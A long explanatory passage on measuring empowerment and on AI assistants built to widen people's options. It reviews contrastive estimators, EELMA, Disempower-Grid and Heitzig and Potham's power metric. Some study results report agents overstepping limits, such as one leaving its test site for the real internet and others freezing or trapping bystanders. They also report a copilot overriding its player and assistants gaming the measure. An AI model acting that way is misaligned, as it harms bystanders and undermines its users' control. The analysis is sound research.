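The other kind of estimate is contrastive. We take a batch of K recorded actions with their outcomes and train a classifier to pick out each action's true outcome from all K outcomes in the batch. The classifier gives each candidate a positive weight w, and the estimate is the average of:

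log₂ [ w(true outcome) / ((w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K) ]

The true outcome's weight is one of the terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K. The estimate therefore can't exceed log₂ K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Poole and colleagues proved that the estimate's average can't exceed the true mutual information.

The estimate can be too low well before it reaches the ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that it isn't a valid estimate of mutual information, because no finite batch gives the true value. The table shows the best possible results for a noise-free agent that brings about all its outcomes equally often.

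| Number of outcomes | True mutual information | Contrastive estimate, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 5.93 bits | 5.75 bits |
| 256 | 8 bits | 7.17 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 7.76 bits |
| 4,096 | 12 bits | 7.94 bits |

With 61 or 256 outcomes, several actions in a batch often have the same outcome, and no classifier can tell which copy belongs to which action. With thousands of outcomes, the ceiling is the main limit, and a comparison between two agents can be very inaccurate. In the last two rows, the agents' true values differ by 2 bits, but the estimates differ by less than 0.2 bits. Doubling the batch raises the ceiling by only 1 bit.

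*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that if a lower bound on mutual information holds with high confidence for every possible distribution, it can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so a better formula would not remove the problem. The number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the mutual information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) notes. Guaranteeing 20 bits would take on the order of a million samples. Some estimators avoid this limit by giving up the high-confidence guarantee, but Poole and colleagues found that these estimators' results vary widely when the mutual information is large.

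We can do better if we know the probability of each outcome given each action, as we might in a simulator. Poole and colleagues show that we can use those probabilities as the weights, and that leaving the true pair out of the average then turns the lower bound into an upper bound. With both bounds, we can tell how far off the estimate could be.

### An estimator for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner adapt the contrastive method to agents that read and write text. Counting works badly for these agents because the same state can have many descriptions, each of which would count as a new state. Their method, EELMA, has four steps:

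1. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into numbers, which a smaller network reduces to a list of 32.
2. From recorded runs, EELMA samples an observation, the action that followed and an observation from some random number of steps later, with near ones more likely than distant ones.
3. Two classifiers learn to pick out the true later observation in batches of 256. One uses the earlier observation and the action, and the other uses only the earlier observation.
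4. EELMA subtracts the second classifier's score for the true later observation from the first's and averages the differences.

The average estimates effective empowerment, which is how much the action adds to what the earlier observation already predicted. The 8-bit ceiling doesn't apply directly because EELMA uses the scores themselves. But contrastive training rewards a classifier only for ranking the candidates in a batch, so adding the same amount to all their scores makes no difference. Ryu and colleagues warn against using such scores directly for this reason. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that these added amounts may not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Some of their estimates are negative, which true mutual information never is. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding the option that none of the candidates is the true one, and this gave the most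 accurate estimates in their tests.

EELMA could still rank states fairly well. The researchers first tested it on text versions of two games, a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four discs, where they could calculate effective empowerment by counting. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values, where 1 would mean an identical order. When another language model reworded the observations, the typical error of counting rose to 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. However, an appendix gives EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi as only 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295, which casts doubt on how well the method handles rewording in that game.

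In both games, agents with higher estimates generally also earned more reward. Several changes to the agents affected both:

- Reasoning: without instructions to reason step by step before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.
- Memory: giving agents their last three responses instead of none raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
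- Model size: larger Qwen2.5 models had higher estimates, but larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models did not consistently do so.

The results were less consistent on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. In three of its four domains, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward, but each figure is based on only four models. In the fourth, online shopping, the estimate had no clear relationship with reward, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, did worse.

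Reward here also depended on speed. On Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded more often than GPT-4o (17% versus 14%) but took more steps, so it earned less reward. Its estimate was also lower (0.39 bits versus 0.71), so the estimate followed reward more closely than success.

Influence that doesn't help with the task can also raise the estimate. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had an estimate similar to o3's. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test site for the real internet, where its actions led to many different pages. On customer-service tasks for a shop, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they often gave invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. On airline tasks, where 28–34% of attempts succeeded, larger models had higher estimates.

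Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest using the method to detect when an agent gains access to something important. In one test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The result is promising for flagging events for a person to check, but it comes from one type of event on one website.

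### Partners who change their behaviour

EELMA assumes that everything outside the agent is an environment with fixed rules, which is risky when the environment includes other agents who learn. Suppose Ben leaves his switch down for one week and up for the next, while Ann tries both positions of her switch every day. She has 1 bit of control throughout, but if we pool the data from the two weeks, we estimate zero, as we did for the captain whose colour code depended on the tide.

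A change in another agent's behaviour can also look like control. Suppose Ann's switch is disconnected, and Ben keeps the light off for a week and then on for a week. If Ann happens to leave her switch down in the first week and up in the second, the pooled data from both weeks will show one bit of influence, though she has none.

Analysing each week separately solves the first problem but leaves less data for each estimate, and counting tends to overstate mutual information when data are scarce. Suppose a gate opens at random half the time and the lever does nothing. If we try each lever position once, the gate will respond differently half the time, and counting would then show 1 bit of control. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that reliable counting takes a number of samples on the order of the square of the number of possible values. With 1,000 possible actions and 1,000 possible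 outcomes, that is about a million samples, and even the best possible estimator would need about a seventh as many. Maximising over the action probabilities makes the overstatement worse, because it favours actions whose results look distinctive by chance.

### Shared causes

A shared cause can look like influence, as with the umbrella and the rain. For example, two copies of the same language model may act alike when they read the same document. If the record includes the document, we can control for it by comparing only cases where it was the same. Otherwise, we have to vary one agent's actions at random, as in the test for undeclared channels.

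A shared cause can also hide real influence. If someone adjusts the heating to offset the cold outside exactly, the room stays at 20 degrees all winter. The recorded data then contain no relationship between the heating and the room's temperature, even though this person controls the temperature almost completely.

### What a log can't show

A log contains only the actions agents took. If Ann never touches her switch, we can't tell from her log whether it works. Salge and colleagues stress that calculating empowerment requires a causal model of what each action would do, and an agent that is free to choose any of them. A log of an agent following its usual policy provides neither, so we can directly estimate only effective empowerment from it.

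We can sometimes get closer to the capacity. If the log records the full state and contains every action in every state, we can learn what each action does, chain these results to predict the outcomes of longer sequences, and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the predictions. The agent doesn't need to have tried all 9.8 million sequences. This works only if no unrecorded cause affects both actions and outcomes, and the other agents keep the policies they had when the data were gathered.

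The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Overestimates are more dangerous when we want to know whether a person still has enough options, while underestimates are more dangerous when we want to limit an AI system's influence.

| Source of error | Effect on estimated empowerment |
|---|---|
| Stopping the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm early | Too low |
| Trying only some action sequences, without noise | Too low |
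| A poor decoder, or a small contrastive batch | Too low |
| Treating effective empowerment as capacity | Too low |
| Counting outcomes from few samples, with noise | Usually too high |
| Testing a decoder on its training data | Usually too high |
| A model that predicts too little noise | Too high |
| Scores with an unknown amount added | Either |
| Other agents that change their policies | Either |
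| An unrecorded shared cause | Either |

Errors can also grow when an estimate becomes a goal. An assistant trained to raise someone's estimated empowerment can do so by giving that person more control or by steering towards situations where the estimate is too high.

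## Agents that act to widen someone else's options

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment needs to know what the person can do, but not what they want. This is attractive because goals are often hard to discover, and someone who can reach more futures can usually pursue more goals. Since 2016, researchers have tried the idea on game characters, simulated helpers and coding assistants. Most considered only the person being helped, although other people may lose options as a result.

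### Why help without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot misreads the person's movements and opens door B. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as C. With B and C open, the person can go to two places or stay put, which gives an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore open B and C without guessing which one the person wanted.

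A robot can guess a person's goal wrongly because people don't always act as its model predicts, or because its list of possible goals leaves out the real one. Even if the robot guesses correctly, it still has to choose how to help. If heavy objects block a corridor, a robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Both get the person there, but a person who is carried has little control over where they go.

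*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) argues that being able to reach many future states helps with most goals, because it includes staying alive and having the resources that many actions require. The paper acknowledges that this may not help with a particular goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A family that has a child has fewer choices of holiday, but we wouldn't want an assistant to stop people from having children. Any goal that involves a commitment could cause the same problem.

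### Game companions and the laws of robotics

Computer-controlled characters in games usually follow scripts or fixed goals, so they often behave foolishly when the game changes. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton's *Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016) proposed a companion that supports the player without a script. Du and colleagues describe the companion's objective as a combination of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and the companion's empowerment over the player.

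The researchers built a dungeon game to test the companion. Salge told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that its three motivations were to stay alive, help the player and sustain the player's empowerment. The first follows from the companion's own empowerment, because a dead character has only one possible future and therefore zero bits of empowerment. The companion's influence over the player presumably keeps it close enough to help.

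Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar combination to robots. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani replace protection of people with the person's empowerment, obedience with the person's empowerment over the robot, and self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment. The influence in the second case runs from person to robot, the opposite direction from the game companion's. The robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions.

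This objective gives a robot a reason to prevent injuries, which would reduce what the person can do, and a reason not to lock the person in a room to keep them safe. But it is a weak substitute for obedience, because a robot that always did the opposite of what it was told would score as high as an obedient one. The three quantities can also conflict, so a designer has to weight or rank them, as Asimov ranked his laws. Salge and Polani intended their scenarios only as proofs of principle.

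### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

Total reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and the designer chooses the weight c.

The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal whenever possible. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

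| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the real one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal from all the cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

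Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would move that block, because the block takes away one of the person's options.

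Calculating empowerment was too slow for tests with real people, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the positions reached by random actions instead. The two measures can rank situations differently. Someone who can reach five neighbouring cells on a line, from −2 to 2, has 2.32 bits of empowerment and a variance of 2. Someone who can reach only the cells at −3 and 3 has 1 bit but a variance of 9. On the grid, the variance method still succeeded in 99–100% of trials, though it took more steps.

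Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It had learned from successful landings but couldn't see the landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus.

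The bonus made the spacecraft slower and more stable, and players said this made parts of the task easier. On average, they also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for giving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. The variance doesn't measure who is in control, since it depends only on where the spacecraft could go. When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the spacecraft's options.

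### Estimating choice by watching

The copilot's designers needed a simulator to find out where random actions would lead. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They propose three measures of the choice available to another agent, the leader:

- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader might be after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
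- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three use the leader's actual policy. If the leader's actions are the only source of randomness, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. Otherwise it is higher, because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know the leader's actions. For example, someone staggering across a ship's deck in a storm has high entropic choice but little control. Franzmeyer and colleagues, however, hold the helper's actions fixed in the calculation, so the helper can't raise the score just by moving randomly.

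In the first test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later options. In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave high weight to later options stood in the corridor's entrance. This kept the leader from entering the corridor, where it would have had few options, but also from reaching the apple.

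A longer horizon prevented this, except with Du and colleagues' method. That method opened the door only at horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear only at one or two, so it passed both tests only at two steps.

Larger environments required the simplest measure, immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Helpers that maximised the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers that maximised the leader's immediate choice learned to protect it by intercepting its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that immediate choice worked better in tag because it gave the helpers feedback at every step instead of only when someone caught the leader.

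However, immediate choice can be high because an agent is undecided rather than because it is free to choose. At a junction, the entropy of a driver's next action is almost zero if the driver knows the way, but higher if the driver is lost and might take any of the roads. A helper could therefore raise the driver's immediate choice by removing the signposts.

### When more influence means more reward

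Myers and colleagues use effective empowerment, estimated with a contrastive method, and add up its discounted values over time:

E = average of Σ γᵗ I(human's action at time t; later state | current state)

An assistant that maximises this sum has a reason to bring the person to places where their actions will matter later, even if they matter little now.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and reward. Let J be the person's total reward, averaged over many possible goals, and let β measure how reliably the person prefers better actions. Then:

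J ≥ (e/β) √E, where e ≈ 2.718

The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the ways of valuing the states, that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is long enough. Under these conditions, quadrupling E doubles the guaranteed minimum of J.

This guarantee is limited, partly because people's goals aren't spread evenly. For example, far more people want to get out of a well than into one. A higher minimum also doesn't mean the actual reward has risen, and an average over goals is a poor guide to the one goal a person has. The guarantee also weakens as β increases, so it is weakest for people who choose most reliably.

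The method worked much better than Du and colleagues' variance method in harder settings. On a grid with two blocks, the variance method learned faster, but both eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, the variance method did worse than a helper that acted at random. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant worked with a simulated person trained to imitate human play.

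| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferring the person's reward | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, one pot was nearly full and another was empty. The assistant waited for the person to put an onion in the empty pot, then added another onion there instead of finishing the nearly full pot.

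Effective empowerment is zero for someone who always takes the best route to one goal, so an assistant may get more reward by keeping people undecided than by helping them settle on a plan. None of the tests involved real people, who might change their habits around such an assistant. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might do so to get more reward.

### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer

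Some coding assistants suggest text as the programmer types. A long suggestion can start well and then commit the programmer to something they didn't want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to complete the predictable part and then stop.

The Empower method starts from existing programs. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then selects the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.2. The first three together have a probability of 0.85, and all four have 0.17. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

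This relates to empowerment because the mutual information between a person's next piece of text and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that next piece. If we can already predict what someone will type, typing it gives them little influence. But unpredictable text may not matter much either. A programmer's choice between two variable names can be as hard to predict as a choice between two algorithms, yet have no effect on what the program does.

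Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In tests where the same model played the programmer, Empower's success rate with one of the three assistants was more than double that of the strongest alternative.

They then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without telling them which was which. One assistant used Empower with a much lower threshold of 1/16. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

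| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be chance. On average, people accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's, because Empower made fewer. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from stopping at the right place and how much from being brief. The simulated tests are better evidence on this, because some of the alternatives there had been trained to make short suggestions.

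### What happens to bystanders

One helper can sometimes widen the options of several people. In another test, Franzmeyer and colleagues had a helper distribute three kinds of goods to two consumers, each of whom disliked one kind. With random distribution, consumers tried to consume a good they didn't have an average of 0.34 times. Helpers that maximised the consumers' choice reduced this to between 0.07 and 0.08, about the same as a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences.

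That helper served everyone concerned, but most personal assistants serve one user who shares the world with others. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the bystanders, the rest of the team, to meet.

To measure such losses, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps discounted. Let J(π) be the average of this sum when the assistant follows policy π. The disempowerment caused by the assistant is:

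D = J(reference policy) − J(assistant's learned policy)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. In the experiments, the reference policy is to act at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, both compared with the reference policy. Suppose each such action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits, and the assistant takes m more of them than the reference policy would, with later ones discounted. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε bits, then the bystander's loss D is at least mδ − ε. For example, if m is 4, δ is 0.5 and ε is 1.5, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

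This argument can count the same loss more than once, because the loss assigned to each action already includes its later consequences. Suppose the assistant takes three moves to shut a door, and the bystander loses 1 bit once it is shut. If switching to the reference policy at any point before then would have left the door open, each move counts as a loss of 1 bit, though the bystander loses only 1 bit in total. The formula can therefore overstate D, and could even make a net gain look like a loss. The theorem is more useful for explaining how disempowerment arises than for calculating it. Disempowerment can happen without any intent to harm if the assistant habitually chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander.

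### Four hundred small worlds

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds, Disempower-Grid, to find out how often this happens. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. The user starts boxed in so that the assistant has something to do.

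The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. On each layout, they trained assistants for two separate objectives, which were to maximise the user's empowerment and to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
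|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives didn't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they did in the last two. Both assistants in a row faced the same layouts, so the layout alone can't explain the difference. Greater ability didn't consistently make matters worse either. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without harming the bystander.

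The definition of disempowerment sets no minimum loss. If any positive D counted, an assistant with no systematic effect would appear to disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts by chance. Most of the rates are close to half. The 96% rate clearly indicates systematic harm, while the 27% and 31% rates suggest that assistants maximising the user's empowerment usually left the bystander with at least as much control as a random assistant would have.

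### How the bystanders lost control

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the layouts with the greatest disempowerment and found a different mechanism at each level of ability:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.
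- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.
- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never had a goal there. The loss was greater under goal inference.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

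The bystander in the corner counts as disempowered only because the reference policy is to act at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the reference policy were instead to do nothing, leaving the box in place would have caused no loss. Whether failing to help someone counts as disempowering them therefore depends on the reference policy.

When the assistant gained the power to freeze the bystander, the rate of disempowerment rose from 58% to 96% if the assistant inferred the user's goal, but fell from 31% to 27% if it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues argue that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment-maximising assistant has less reason to stop those movements because it already allows for them, calculating the user's empowerment on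 the assumption that the bystander moves at random.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. A bystander who moves at random can still get in the user's way, so some incentive to freeze them should remain. The random reference assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes disempowerment less likely to show up in this row. The fall of four percentage points is within the sampling error, so the freezing power may have had no effect under the second objective.

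### Giving weight to the bystander

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues had used such a sum to help agents coordinate. Yang and colleagues tried it in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal.

An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

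The paper doesn't explain why 96% of these layouts showed disempowerment, when the rates for the same objective in the main experiment were 27–56%. The main experiment used random walls, boxes and starting positions, while this one varied where the keys and goals were. If the layouts were otherwise similar, a single arrangement that set the user against the bystander could account for most of the 106 cases. Having to fetch a key may also have created more conflicts over space. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how common disempowerment is, and the remedy may work better or worse in other kinds of layout.

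The sum gives both people equal weight, though Yang and colleagues note that no weighting is objectively correct. The sum also doesn't depend on how control is divided, so 4 bits for one person and none for the other counts the same as 2 bits each. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each can do.

### What the small worlds leave out

Yang and colleagues define empowerment using the policies that the agents actually follow, but they estimate it with everyone moving at random, including the assistant. They vary only the agent's first action and then record where the agent is after three steps. In an open field, this would give the grid robot from the first example 0.71 bits, whereas its full three-step empowerment is 4.64 bits. The estimate also misses any control that a bystander loses because the assistant is ready to respond. If the assistant would block whichever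 way the bystander turned, the estimate wouldn't fall until the assistant had moved into the bystander's path.

The small grid also matters, because three agents on 25 cells are bound to get in each other's way, and conflicts might be rarer on a larger grid. From the middle of an empty 5 × 5 grid, an agent can reach 21 of the 25 cells within three steps, so the short horizon covers most of this world. On a larger grid, the same horizon would not include a blocked road four steps away.

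The simulated bystander keeps taking the shortest path to its goal, even if the assistant blocks or freezes it every time. A real person might find another route, move a box back or complain to the user, any of which could reduce the loss. But they might also start avoiding the places where the assistant works, which would reduce their options even when the assistant wasn't in the way.

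## Counting the goals a person can attain

Empowerment measures how much a person can influence outcomes, whether or not they could want any of those outcomes. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring how reliably the person could attain each goal in a large family of possible goals. They introduced the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rebuilt the theory from explicit requirements. A robot that uses their measure never tries to find out which goal a person actually has.

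### From single goals to individual power

A goal here is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is at home. The person's capability for goal g is the discounted chance that they would attain it from state s if they were pursuing it:

C(s, g) = E[γᴺ]

This is the reachability formula of Krakovna and colleagues, with N as the number of steps until the goal holds. They assumed the best possible policy, whereas here the person follows the policy the robot's model predicts for someone with that goal, including their mistakes and habits.

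Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

Someone who can attain k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one person chooses which of two coins to flip. The first coin yields tea or coffee and the second yields juice or water, so the person can get any of the four drinks half the time. Another person chooses directly between tea and coffee.

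| | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals at 50% each | log₂(4 × 0.5) = 1 bit | log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits |
| Two goals at 100% each | log₂(2 × 1) = 1 bit | log₂(2 × 1) = 1 bit |

Both people have 1 bit of empowerment, so only the higher exponent favours the person who can count on getting what they choose.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the counting rule for menus. They require that power depend only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to, and that it increase with each one. A goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher, and unattainable goals must contribute nothing. These conditions imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term f(C) for each goal.

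Three further requirements determine the form of the two functions. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so f must curve upwards. Discounting every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking, so f must be a power function with an exponent above 1. The power of two independent situations taken together must be the sum of their separate powers, so the outer function must be a logarithm.

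The requirements don't say how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because of a symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, power is log₂ k, and if pure chance decides among them, an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k. This is a weak argument, since another of their requirements rules out negative power altogether. Every state must belong to some goal, so the person has always attained at least one. (The examples here leave that goal out, as Heitzig and Potham do in their own one-step examples.)

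A person can also have individual power without making any difference to what happens. If each room is a possible goal and delays don't matter, the woman whose porters carry her through ten rooms has 3.32 bits of individual power but no empowerment. The 2025 paper avoided this by having each possible course of events satisfy exactly one goal, but the 2026 requirements allow goals to overlap.

### Adding up people, moments and uncertain futures

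The next layer combines everyone's individual power at a given moment:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), summed over all people

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. When ξ is 1, each person adds 1 divided by the effective number of goals they can attain, so people with few attainable goals dominate the sum.

| Ann's power | Ben's power | Plain sum | Aggregate with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.00 bits |
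| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 bits |
| 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits | just under 0 bits |

The plain sum, Yang and colleagues' remedy for bystanders, ranks the fourth row highest. With the new aggregate, no amount of power for Ann makes up for Ben having none. Its form follows from requirements like those for goals, plus two others: adding a person with unlimited power must leave the aggregate unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise it.

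Smaller losses can be made up by someone else's gains, but the gain must be larger if that person can already attain more goals. If Ann can attain 100 goals and loses one, the 2025 paper implies that Ben, who can also attain 100, would need to gain two to compensate. Someone who can attain 200 would need to gain five.

Heitzig and Potham prove that cutting one person from 1 bit of choice to 0 can't be offset by raising k others from 1 bit to any level, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains to only one other. Raising two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each outweighs the loss. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20, and the robot would then attend almost entirely to whoever has the least choice.

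The aggregate also falls whenever a person joins the population. One person with 3 bits gives an aggregate of 3, while ten people with 3 bits each give −0.32. A robot that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them, unless its designers chose which people to count in some other way. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics but leave them unresolved.

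Long-term power then combines the aggregates over time and over uncertain futures:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η Pₜ))^ρ], summed over all later times t

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor, η sets its aversion to unevenness over time, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. At both steps the requirements allow three forms, and Heitzig and Potham pick the one that penalises unevenness or risk. For example, without discounting, the robot would prefer 2 bits today and 2 tomorrow to 1 today and 3 tomorrow.

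The robot maximises this quantity only softly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β Q), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, adjusted for risk. With β = 5, an action that is better by 1 bit is 32 times as likely. The choice is soft because the measure surely misses some aspects of power, and pushing it to its maximum could ruin them. But the 2025 paper notes that, since every action has some chance of being chosen, such a robot could press a switch that destroys the world. It suggests that the robot plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, so that it stays away from such switches.

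### What the robot would probably do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in several small situations. In the first, the robot decides how many options to offer. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With an exponent of 2, the best menu has 19 options:

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one wanted | Individual power |
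|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits |

The robot therefore stops adding options at some point, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding them. Heitzig and Potham describe the result as a menu that doesn't overwhelm people. That description is generous, because the person gets the wrong item almost half the time. A more careful person would get a longer menu and would still succeed only about half the time. Higher exponents give shorter menus.

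The robot also asks for confirmation before it carries out an order. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, acting at once gives a capability of 0.89 for each of two possible orders. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly because the added delay outweighs the reduction in errors. The 2025 paper predicted two confirmations for the same numbers because its formula did not discount the final, successful round.

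Another prediction is that the robot will commit itself in advance. Suppose it can perform task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a rational person can get either task, which is 1 bit. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and gets each task half the time, which is −1 bit when the exponent is 2. Unlabelled buttons are worse than no choice, since a robot that always performed A would leave the person with 0 bits.

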